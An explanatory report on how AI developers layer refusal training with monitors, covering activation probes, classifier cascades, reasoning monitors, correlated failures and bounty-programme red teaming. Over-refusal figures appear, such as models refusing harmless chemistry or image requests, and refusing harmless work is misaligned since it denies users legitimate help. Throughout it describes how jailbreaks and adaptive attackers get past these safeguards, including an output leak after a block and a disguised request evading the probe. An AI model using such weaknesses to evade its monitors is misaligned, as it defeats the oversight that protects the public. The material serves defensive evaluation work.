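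Reasoning can take a lot of compute even when a filter limits how much traffic it checks. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which adds up to 19% to the compute used for everything else. The figure isn't specific to text or biology, and OpenAI also uses its reasoning monitor to check images and videos during generation. The company uses relatively large amounts of compute for safety reasoning at launch, when its policies tend to be strictest. In some cases it runs the reasoning alongside the answer so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes afterwards if the monitor finds something unsafe.

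OpenAI still used the two tiers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but had changed the first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first tier now combines an updated version of the older topic classifier with classifiers that read the policy model's internal activations. If any of them flags an exchange, it goes to the reasoning monitor. A harmful exchange gets past the first tier only if every classifier misses it, but each classifier can also add false alarms.

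For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has another safeguard based on activations, which it introduced with GPT-5.6. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, so most false alarms should delay the answer rather than block it. Shortly before the launch of Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could still slow or stop legitimate work, sometimes on tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

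### How an activation probe works

An external classifier, even a small one, has to process the whole exchange itself. An activation probe avoids most of that work by reading the policy model's activations, which the model has already computed, and calculating from them how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Anthropic's works like this:

1. The policy model processes a token in the usual way.
2. The system joins the activations from all the layers into one long list, ψ<sub>*t*</sub>, where *t* is the token's position.
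3. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*. This gives a score, which can be any positive or negative number.
4. A standard function, the sigmoid σ, converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

In one line,

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · ψ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights. For an invented probe with only two activations, let the weights be 4 and 1 and the constant −2. If the activations at one token are 0.5 and −1, the score is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, which the sigmoid converts to 27%. If they are 1.5 and 0.5 at a later token, the score is 4.5 and the probability 99%.

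Training finds the weights and the constant. The probe makes a prediction for each token in a labelled exchange, and the training program calculates a penalty called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.1 if that probability was 90%, 2.3 if it was 10%, and 4.6 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes count most. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this many times. Cunningham and colleagues combine this penalty with the token weighting and the averaging over 16 tokens that they use for streamed answers. They needed only about a quarter of their training exchanges, since adding more didn't improve the probe.

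The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. In the paper's example, a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer has 188,416 activations per token, so the probe performs about 377,000 operations per token. A small external model with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The policy model already computes the activations to generate its answer, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

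Even so, the probe was surprisingly accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, setting every monitor to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against a probe that read all the layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did better than the small classifier from the first stage of the earlier cascade, and almost as well as the larger one from the second. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions. That would be a serious fault in a monitor that blocks answers on its own, but it matters much less in a first stage.

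Probes also have practical disadvantages. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model. A company that uses someone else's model through an API usually can't see the activations. A service that checks for many kinds of harm may need many probes. *GateWatch* (2026), which proposes a more compact design, describes a stress test with 1,000 probes running alongside one model. At 377,000 operations each, 1,000 ordinary probes would need 377 million operations per token, which is still under 5% of what the small external model needs. Memory use and delay could become a problem before the amount of computation does.

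### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues studied how well such probes work on kinds of text missing from the probes' training data. The study covered only the user's side of the conversation, so it doesn't show how well probes monitor answers as the model writes them.

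Very long prompts caused the most trouble. A user can give Gemini about a million tokens, such as several code repositories, and a harmful request may take up only a few dozen of them. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt gives those tokens too little weight to detect the request. One such probe, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones. A probe that learned to give important tokens more weight still missed 88% of long attacks.

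Training on long prompts largely solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues found a cheaper solution: averaging over only ten tokens at a time and using the highest average as the prompt's score. This probe was trained only on short prompts, yet it missed 3% of long attacks. But it flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, while the version that averaged over everything flagged none. One probe that used the highest single-token scores instead caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, because any of a million tokens could score high by chance.

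The ten-token probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to do the same job. They compared the two on several kinds of request:

| | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harmless requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
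| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Neither monitor was better at everything, which helps explain why combining them worked. The two-threshold rule consulted Flash on about 8% of cases and made fewer errors than either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that cascade would send only about 2% of the work to Flash, so it presumably uses different thresholds. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

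Consulting the language model more often eventually made the results worse, because its mistakes started to replace the probe's correct verdicts. At every level of spending, Flash also gave better results as the second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger, more expensive model that reasons before it answers, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

At the threshold used in the last row of the table, the probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. If a cascade escalated only what the probe flagged at that threshold, those attacks would never reach the second stage. The developer would have to lower the threshold, and pay for more escalations, until the probe caught enough of them.

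### Anthropic's four systems

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of monitors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how much compute each system used relative to the first, and its refusal rate, which is the share of real queries it refused.

| System | How it works | Relative compute | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
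| Last generation | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Replacing the single exchange classifier with a cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, but only part of that saving came from the cascade itself. Cunningham and colleagues also switched to a newer model and made their software more efficient, and they attribute a factor of 3 to the new second-stage classifier alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The cost formula predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures may explain some of the difference.

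The formula fits the step to the production system almost exactly. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute is 0.055 units, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, close to the paper's reported figure of roughly 8.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system bases its verdict on both scores, adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and with a threshold of 0 the system would let the answer continue. Including the probe's score improves accuracy because the two tend to make different mistakes, and it doesn't require running another model because the probe has already run.

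The production system is the cheapest, and testers found serious jailbreaks in it less often than in the other three systems. But it would refuse about 5,000 of every ten million queries, compared with about 3,600 for the two-stage cascade. The probe may cause the extra refusals, since it flags more harmless science queries and contributes more than half of the final score. The systems also went into use at different times, so changes in what people asked may explain some of the difference.

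The often quoted refusal rate of 0.38% and roughly 23% extra compute belong to the original system from January 2025, not to any of the four in the table. In the table, "last generation" means a later implementation of the same design, which refused far fewer queries. The new system's improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in the refusal rate, which is correct relative to the original 0.38%. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is 32%, and compared with the two-stage cascade, refusals rose by 39%. The fortyfold reduction in compute emphasised in the paper is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the last-generation system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

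Anthropic's figure of about 1% extra computing cost also depends on how much the policy model costs to run. The company calculated it for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. With a policy model that costs a fifth as much to run, the same second-stage classifier would add about 5%.

### The December 2025 shadow deployment

A developer can estimate refusal rates on a public set of conversations, but the rate in production may be very different. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused less than 0.05% of production traffic.

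Anthropic therefore tried the production system in a shadow deployment, running it on real traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system monitored conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts at misuse, in which case the false-positive rate is a little lower than 0.05%.

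A shadow deployment lets a developer find mistakes before the monitor wrongly blocks anyone's answer. It also measures the escalation rate, which determines almost the whole cost when the first stage is a probe. If escalations doubled from 5.5% to 11%, perhaps because more biologists started using the service, the cost of monitoring would double. In the earlier cascade, a rise from 10% to 20% would have added only 23%, because most of the cost came from the first stage.

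However, a shadow deployment can't measure recall. The log contains the exchanges the system flagged, but finding the harmful ones it missed would require people or another model to search the remaining 99.95% of traffic. A shadow deployment also doesn't show how users react to being blocked, because they never see the verdicts. Once the system starts blocking, some people with harmless questions will rephrase them and try again, and an adaptive attacker will try something else, so the flag and escalation rates may change.

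## How much the two layers block together

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the policy model writes it and the monitor then misses it. For a given set of harmful requests, let *a* be the share that the policy model answers harmfully, and *m* the share of those answers that the monitor misses. The share of requests that succeed is then

released = *a* × *m*.

If the policy model answers 10% of a set of jailbreak prompts and the monitor misses 5% of those answers, the attack success rate is 0.5%.

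The formula holds only if *m* is the monitor's miss rate on harmful answers that the policy model failed to refuse. To measure it, a developer runs the attacks on the policy model and gives the monitor only the harmful answers that result. A miss rate measured on plainly worded harmful questions, most of which the policy model would have refused, can be far too low.

The monitor's miss rate, *m*, can change when the policy model changes, because it depends on which requests get past refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If every request they didn't refuse got a harmful answer, *a* fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include *m* for the remaining answers, so it doesn't show how often an attack gets past both layers. The requests that Astra still answers may also be harder for a monitor to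 recognise.

Suppose the older model answers 410 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and the monitor misses 41 of those answers, or 10%. The newer model answers 85, and the monitor misses 17 of those, or 20%. The monitor's miss rate doubles even though the monitor is the same, but the number of harmful answers released falls from 41 to 17.

### When both layers fail on the same requests

Suppose a developer tests the two layers separately on 1,000 harmful requests. The policy model answers 100 of them. To test the monitor on all 1,000, the developer gets answers from a helpful-only model, which is trained to help with everything, and the monitor misses 50 of those answers. The number of harmful answers the combined system would release depends on how many of the 50 misses are among the 100 requests that the policy model answers. Multiplying 10% by 5% gives 0.5%, or 5 released answers, which is correct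 only if the monitor also misses 5% of the answers to those 100 requests.

| Relation between failures | Misses among 900 refused requests | Misses among 100 answered requests | Conditional miss rate | Released, of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 45 | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mostly the same requests | 10 | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| Never the same requests | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In all three cases, the policy model refuses 90% of requests and the monitor catches 95% of answers when each is tested separately. Multiplying their failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if the failures are unrelated. When the failures mostly coincide, the monitor still stops 60 of the 100 harmful answers, but the other 40 get through, eight times as many as the developer expected.

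The two layers are likely to fail together when they have similar weaknesses, for example because a developer built both from the same model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first paper on Anthropic's system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype with classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. The researchers later found that classifiers worked better when trained from a base model. They suspect that safety training teaches a model a definition of harm that interferes with the written constitution. Starting from a base model might also keep the classifier from inheriting the refusal policy's weaknesses, but they didn't test this.

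Some jailbreaks instead make answers easier for the monitor to classify. The output classifiers in the same study did better on answers to unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak than to familiar ones. One likely reason is that the unfamiliar prompts made the policy model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

A jailbreak that weakens the policy model also makes the released answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. It scored 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. The gap between the two jailbreaks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

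### Wrongly blocked requests add up

A harmless request fails if either layer stops it. If the policy model refuses a share *o* of harmless requests and the monitor blocks a share *f* of the remaining ones, the total loss is

*o* + (1 − *o*) × *f*.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much the two layers block together on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, so together they would have stopped 7%. Some of these refusals may have been correct, because the researchers selected the conversations by subject without checking that each was harmless.

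The classifiers raised the refusal rate on general traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about a ninth of the increase on chemistry. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of chemistry questions from a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% of those from a general knowledge test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

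Overlap between the layers helps when they wrongly block harmless requests. If both would block the same chemistry question, the user loses one answer, but if each blocks a different question, the user loses two. A developer therefore wants the layers to miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones, and can't easily arrange both.

Once a monitor is in place, making the policy model refuse more may prevent little additional harm. OpenAI tested this in image generation, using the same system safeguards with three policy models and a set of adversarial prompts written by people. The results appear in the o3 and o4-mini system card:

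| Model deciding whether to refuse | Unsafe output avoided | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 86% |
| o3 | 98% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 64% |

With o3 in place of GPT-4o, unsafe output fell from 4% to 2%, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 14% to 45%. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would have a smaller share of their harmless requests refused. OpenAI concluded that the models performed about equally well, which is fair for safety but not for harmless requests.

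### Anthropic's automated test of 2025

The best-known figures for a model with and without a monitor are Anthropic's 86% and 4.4%. They come from an automated test on chemical weapons, which worked like this:

1. Sharma and colleagues chose ten harmful questions and generated many jailbreak prompts for each. They combined published attacks, attacks from internal testing and automatic changes to the wording.
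2. They removed prompts that couldn't get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. Some prompts garble a question so badly that no model can answer it, and these would have made the safeguards look better than they were.
3. They set aside 5,681 attempts built from elements that they hadn't used to train the classifiers. Some were new kinds of attack, and some were designed to get around classifiers.
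4. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusal training alone, then with an input classifier and an output classifier added.
5. A language model compared the answers with those of the helpful-only model. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the same topics, including at least two harmful ones, and a final check confirmed that it answered the original question.

Anthropic's announcement puts the number of prompts at 10,000. On that basis, Claude alone stopped about 1,400 and gave harmful answers to 8,600. With the classifiers, 440 attacks succeeded. The conditional miss rate is therefore

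*m* = 4.4% / 86% = 5.1%.

This calculation works because both percentages come from the same attacks on the same policy model. Answers vary slightly between runs, but this should make little difference over thousands of prompts.

Anthropic's 2025 announcement reports that the protected system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, including those that Claude refused without help. A year later, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's safety training. The exact figures are 95.6% for the whole system and 94.9% for the classifiers. They are close only because Claude refused so few of these prompts on its own. If Claude had refused 90% of them and the classifiers had missed the same share of the rest, the system would have stopped 99.5%.

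With 10,000 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 4.7% to 5.6%. The real uncertainty is larger because the prompts covered only ten questions and many reused the same elements. The paper also attributes the result to the 5,681 held-out attempts. If these were the whole test, about 250 attacks succeeded rather than 440, though the percentages and the miss rate are the same.

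The main test judged complete answers, but in use the output classifier stops an answer while the policy model is writing it, possibly after some of the harm is done. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer the output classifier stopped at the point where it would have acted, and 117 of these (1.17% of all attempts) already contained harmful information. Even if every unblocked answer was harmful, these late blocks and the misses together would be about 4.5% of attempts.

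### What each layer stopped

In another test, Sharma and colleagues added the layers one at a time, using a random sample of the prompts people had written while trying to break the prototype.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Share of the previous row's attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | 88% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 14% |
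| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% | 25% |

The output classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that reached it. It might well have caught a larger share on its own, because the input classifier had already removed the easier cases. These miss rates depend on the order of the layers, so they can't be used to rank the two classifiers.

Refusal training seems to have contributed very little, partly because of the choice of prompts. People had written the prompts for a system with classifiers, and many had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers. This is probably why even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts. The prototype was also far too strict for a real product, blocking about 44% of normal traffic. An improved version blocked only about 1.74% and had an even lower attack success rate, but nobody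 had written the prompts with that version in mind.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared monitors that protected different Claude models. They argued that the difference in models hardly affected the comparison, because the classifiers determine most of the system's resistance to jailbreaks. That is reasonable when the policy model fails on 86% of attacks, since lowering that rate to 70% without changing the monitor would reduce successful attacks by less than a fifth. It is less reasonable for a model like Astra, because a policy model that fails on 8.5% of attacks instead of 41% can reduce successful attacks as much as a large improvement in the monitor.

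### OpenAI's test of the o3 monitor

Testers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated how its reasoning monitor for o3 and o4-mini would have acted on those conversations. The monitor missed 4 of them, for a recall of 98.7%.

Testing on conversations that had already turned out unsafe is the right way to estimate a conditional miss rate. But with only four misses in 309 conversations, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35% to 3.3%. The interval also assumes that the conversations were independent, so the uncertainty is greater if one tester produced many of them in a similar way.

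The simulation also didn't cover attackers who try another approach after an answer is blocked. OpenAI acknowledges this and relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them. The card gives no false-positive rate alongside the 98.7%, so readers can't tell how many harmless biology answers the monitor would have blocked at the same setting.

Miss rates can vary greatly with the test cases. The reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent missed 16.2% of a deliberately difficult test set. That is more than twelve times the rate for o3, but the monitors and tests differ, so the higher rate doesn't mean that OpenAI's monitoring got worse.

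Multiplying the 1.3% by o3's 8% failure rate on OpenAI's difficult refusal test gives 0.1%, which is not a sound estimate of the chance that a harmful request gets past both layers. The refusal test covers subjects such as harassment, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and has no category specifically for biological or chemical weapons, which the monitor was built for. To use the formula, OpenAI would need the share of the testers' harmful biology requests that the policy model answered, but the card reports only how many unsafe conversations the testers found.

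The published figures imply that, without the monitor, the testers found an unsafe conversation about every 3 hours. With it, 4 would have got through in 1,000 hours (confidence interval about 1 to 10), or one every 250 hours. This estimate applies only to testers who don't change their approach after a block.

### Why repeated attempts are hard to predict

A low miss rate can still leave an attacker with a good chance of success over many attempts. If the monitor misses each harmful answer with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* answers is

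1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With a miss rate of 1.3%, the chance that the monitor misses at least one of 50 harmful answers is 1 − 0.987<sup>50</sup>, or about 48%. The ends of the confidence interval for o3's monitor put this chance at 16% and 81%.

The calculation assumes that the policy model has already given 50 harmful answers instead of refusing. If it answered only one attempt in ten, each attempt would have a 0.13% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be only about 6%. The attacker would need about 500 attempts to bring that chance back to 48%.

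Real attempts aren't independent, however. A classifier gives the same text much the same score each time, so resending a blocked request achieves little. If each attacker had only one method, and the monitor always caught 98.7% of methods and never caught the rest, only 1.3% of attackers would ever succeed, however often they tried. An attacker who changes methods after each block does better than this, and may even do better than the 48% for independent attempts, because each result helps with the next attempt.

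The system can also respond to repeated attempts. When OpenAI's biology safeguards block an answer, they trigger a review that can end in a suspended account. If OpenAI stopped an attacker after ten harmful answers, the chance of a miss under the independent model would fall from 48% to 12%. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitors look at more context for high-risk users. An attacker can avoid some of these measures by opening new accounts.

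Correlation matters even more when an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues modelled a project with 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. With full help from an unprotected model, each step works 95% of the time, so the whole project works 7.7% of the time. For the protected system, they based their assumptions on their most successful human tester. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, which again works 95% of the time, and a 40% chance of a partial answer, which works 50% of the time. The average chance per step is then

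0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.77<sup>50</sup>, or about 2 in a million. This is about 36,000 times lower than without the safeguards. In the paper's own simulation, the median reduction is about 100,000 times.

Nearly all of this reduction comes from treating the steps as independent. If 60% of attackers had a jailbreak that worked at every step, and the others got only partial answers throughout, the average chance of success would be 0.6 × 7.7%, or 4.6%. The safeguards would then reduce the chance of success by a factor of only 1.7. The share of detailed answers is 60% in both cases, so an average attack success rate is a poor measure of the danger from universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration and acknowledge that real steps depend on one another and that people can ask follow-up questions to correct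 mistakes.

### Blocking on either verdict or averaging the scores

In most systems that pair a policy model with a monitor, the user doesn't get an answer if the policy model refuses or the monitor blocks its output. A developer with several monitors can block an answer if any of them flags it, or average their scores and compare the average with one threshold.

Anthropic's 2025 system blocked a request if either the input classifier or the output classifier flagged it. False positives from both classifiers count toward the total that the developer can accept, so Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds together. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the false positive rate on WildChat conversations with several turns could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

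Averaging can make better use of the same allowance. In this invented example, the developer has set the thresholds so that both rules block the same number of harmless exchanges overall:

| Exchange | Score from A | Score from B | Block if either is above 2.5 | Block if the average is above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but A scores it high | 3 | −3 | Blocked | Released |
| Harmful, moderately high scores from both | 2 | 2 | Released | Blocked |
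| Harmful, but only A scores it high | 4 | −3 | Blocked | Released |

Averaging the scores lets monitor B correct a false alarm from monitor A, and it combines two moderate signs of harm that are each too weak alone. But a low score from B can also cancel a correct warning from A, so blocking an answer when either monitor flags it is better if each specialises in a different kind of harm. A malware classifier's low score, for example, is no reason to release an answer about nerve agents.

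How much averaging helps depends on how closely the monitors' errors are related. If the errors in both scores have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two monitors reduces the variance by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, by 25% if the correlation is 0.5, and by half if the errors are uncorrelated. A second monitor that makes nearly the same mistakes as the first is therefore of little use, even if it is accurate.

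Cunningham and colleagues tested this on the same recorded jailbreak attempts they had used to test their activation probe. They paired the probe with each of the cascade's two external classifiers, and the classifiers with each other. They set every system to the same refusal rate so that no pair could do better by blocking more. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it took more compute.

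To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the jailbreak attempts by each monitor's score and compared the rankings. The rankings from the probe and the larger external classifier agreed less than those from the two external classifiers. They conclude that the probe and the external classifier make more independent errors. This evidence is indirect, because two accurate monitors can also produce similar rankings by being right about the same cases, but it fits the larger gain from averaging. The difference probably comes from the monitors' different inputs, since all three were trained on similar data.

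The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attempts they used to measure success, which can make a result look slightly too good. But for the probe and the larger classifier, equal weights did almost as well as the best ones, so the gain doesn't depend on precise tuning. The production system's weights are also close to equal.

Averaging also worked in a cascade with the probe as the first stage. On the recorded attempts, the cascade stopped more attacks than the external classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. In production, where the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, the classifier's compute use fell only by a factor of about 18.

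These tests compared monitors with each other, not with the refusal policy. A probe reads the activations of the same model that decides whether to refuse, so a disguised request that leaves no sign of harm in those activations could get past both the probe and the refusal policy. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. The probe's attack success rate of about 1.4% doesn't show whether the two layers tend to miss the same attacks, because it is a share of all attempts, including those that the policy model refused. A direct test would measure how often the probe misses harmful answers that the policy model gave, and compare that with how often it misses a helpful-only model's answers to requests that the policy model refused.

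## Testing against people who try to get past both layers

When a monitor blocks an attack, a person can try something else, so replaying recorded attacks doesn't test how well a system resists people who adapt. Developers test this by paying people to attack the system with both layers in place, a practice known as red teaming.

### Why old attacks make a system look safer than it is

Developers train and tune their safeguards on known attacks, so a good result on those attacks, or on close relatives of them, mostly shows that the developer has fixed old problems. Anthropic reduced this effect in its 2025 automated test by holding some attacks back from training. But a team that reruns the held-back attacks after every change, and keeps the changes that raise the score, gradually tunes the system to those attacks too. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can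 lead to this kind of overfitting, and recommend regular tests with people. Replays of old conversations, like OpenAI's test of the o3 monitor, also leave out whatever the attacker would have done after the block.

Two tests of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026 had very different results. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks with harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got the model to answer questions about offensive cyber work. The two groups used different requests, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer who had seen only the first result would have been too confident.

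Those 30 jailbreaks weren't a random sample, because developers have had time to prepare for the public ones. Even in a random sample, 0 successes out of 30 would be compatible with nearly 10% of all jailbreaks working.

### How a test with paid testers works

Anthropic has used much the same method for all its Constitutional Classifiers:

1. Anthropic writes target questions about a dangerous subject, ten for the first bounty programme and eight for later tests. Testers look for a single jailbreak that gets answers to all of them.
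2. A helpful-only model answers the same questions. A language model turns these answers into a rubric for each question, which lists the key information they contain.
3. A language model checks each answer that a tester submits against the rubric. The answer passes if it scores at least half as much as the unprotected model's answers do on average. If those average 14 points, the tester needs 7.
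4. Anthropic pays testers according to how many questions they pass.
5. To compare systems, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability", called a serious finding here, if it passes more than five of the eight questions. They divide the number of serious findings by the number of queries that testers sent, in thousands.

A rubric based on the unprotected model's answers is a fair standard, because a weak model would give a vague answer even without safeguards. Grading against a textbook instead would wrongly attribute that vagueness to the safeguards.

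Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on. An answer can therefore pass without being much use to an attacker, or fail even though it contains the one detail the attacker needs.

Some people sign up for free access to a model and then use it for their own work. Counting their ordinary chats would make the system look harder to break, so Cunningham and colleagues count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked.

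### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic's phrase "over 3,000 hours" refers to the low end of that range.

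Participants submitted 113 reports, and none passed all ten questions. Nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, instead of half as much, no report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six even with all their reports combined. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports passed the hardest one and more than 30 passed the easiest.

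The participants had some advantages over real attackers. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had passed and let them revise the report once. But they also had less reason to persist. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, and paid in full for an answer with half the detail. Sharma and colleagues accept that people with stronger incentives might have found better attacks. The prototype was also too strict for a real product, so its success doesn't show that a usable system would have resisted attacks equally well.

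One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, which had worked correctly. It was still a failure of the whole system, because an attacker can use the leaked text whichever component let it through. Cunningham and colleagues found more errors of this kind in later systems and now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

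### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then let anyone attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The results cover 339 participants who passed at least one question. Together they had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but not with a method general enough to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

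That makes one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If Anthropic had counted all 13,960 people who tried the demonstration, the rate would have been one in more than 10,000 hours. The smaller group is the better choice because most of the others were probably just curious, but the rate depends heavily on who is counted.

The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader with these problems fixed would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. This didn't affect the main result, because Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped just short of the last question.

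Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service. Participants found out from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weakness. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can continue past seven days, and the successes came late, after participants had had time to learn.

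Willison objected to the bounty programme's focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic argued that a long project needs many answers. This is convincing for weapons that take months to make, but less convincing if an attacker already has most of the knowledge and lacks one piece, and more than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question. The later tests partly meet Willison's objection, because answering six of the eight questions is enough for a serious finding. But Anthropic also lowered the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers had less reason to report them.

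### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues report the rates of serious findings for the four later systems per thousand queries. The table shows them per million, which is easier to read, and the intervals in the last column are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| System | Serious findings | Queries | Findings per million | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
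| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals assume that findings occur independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of findings is μ, the chance of seeing at most one is

e<sup>−μ</sup>(1 + μ).

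The probability of one or fewer findings falls to 2.5% when the expected number, μ, is 5.57. The production system had one finding in 198,000 queries, so the upper end of its interval is 5.57 / 0.198, or 28.1 findings per million queries. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of one or more findings is 2.5%.

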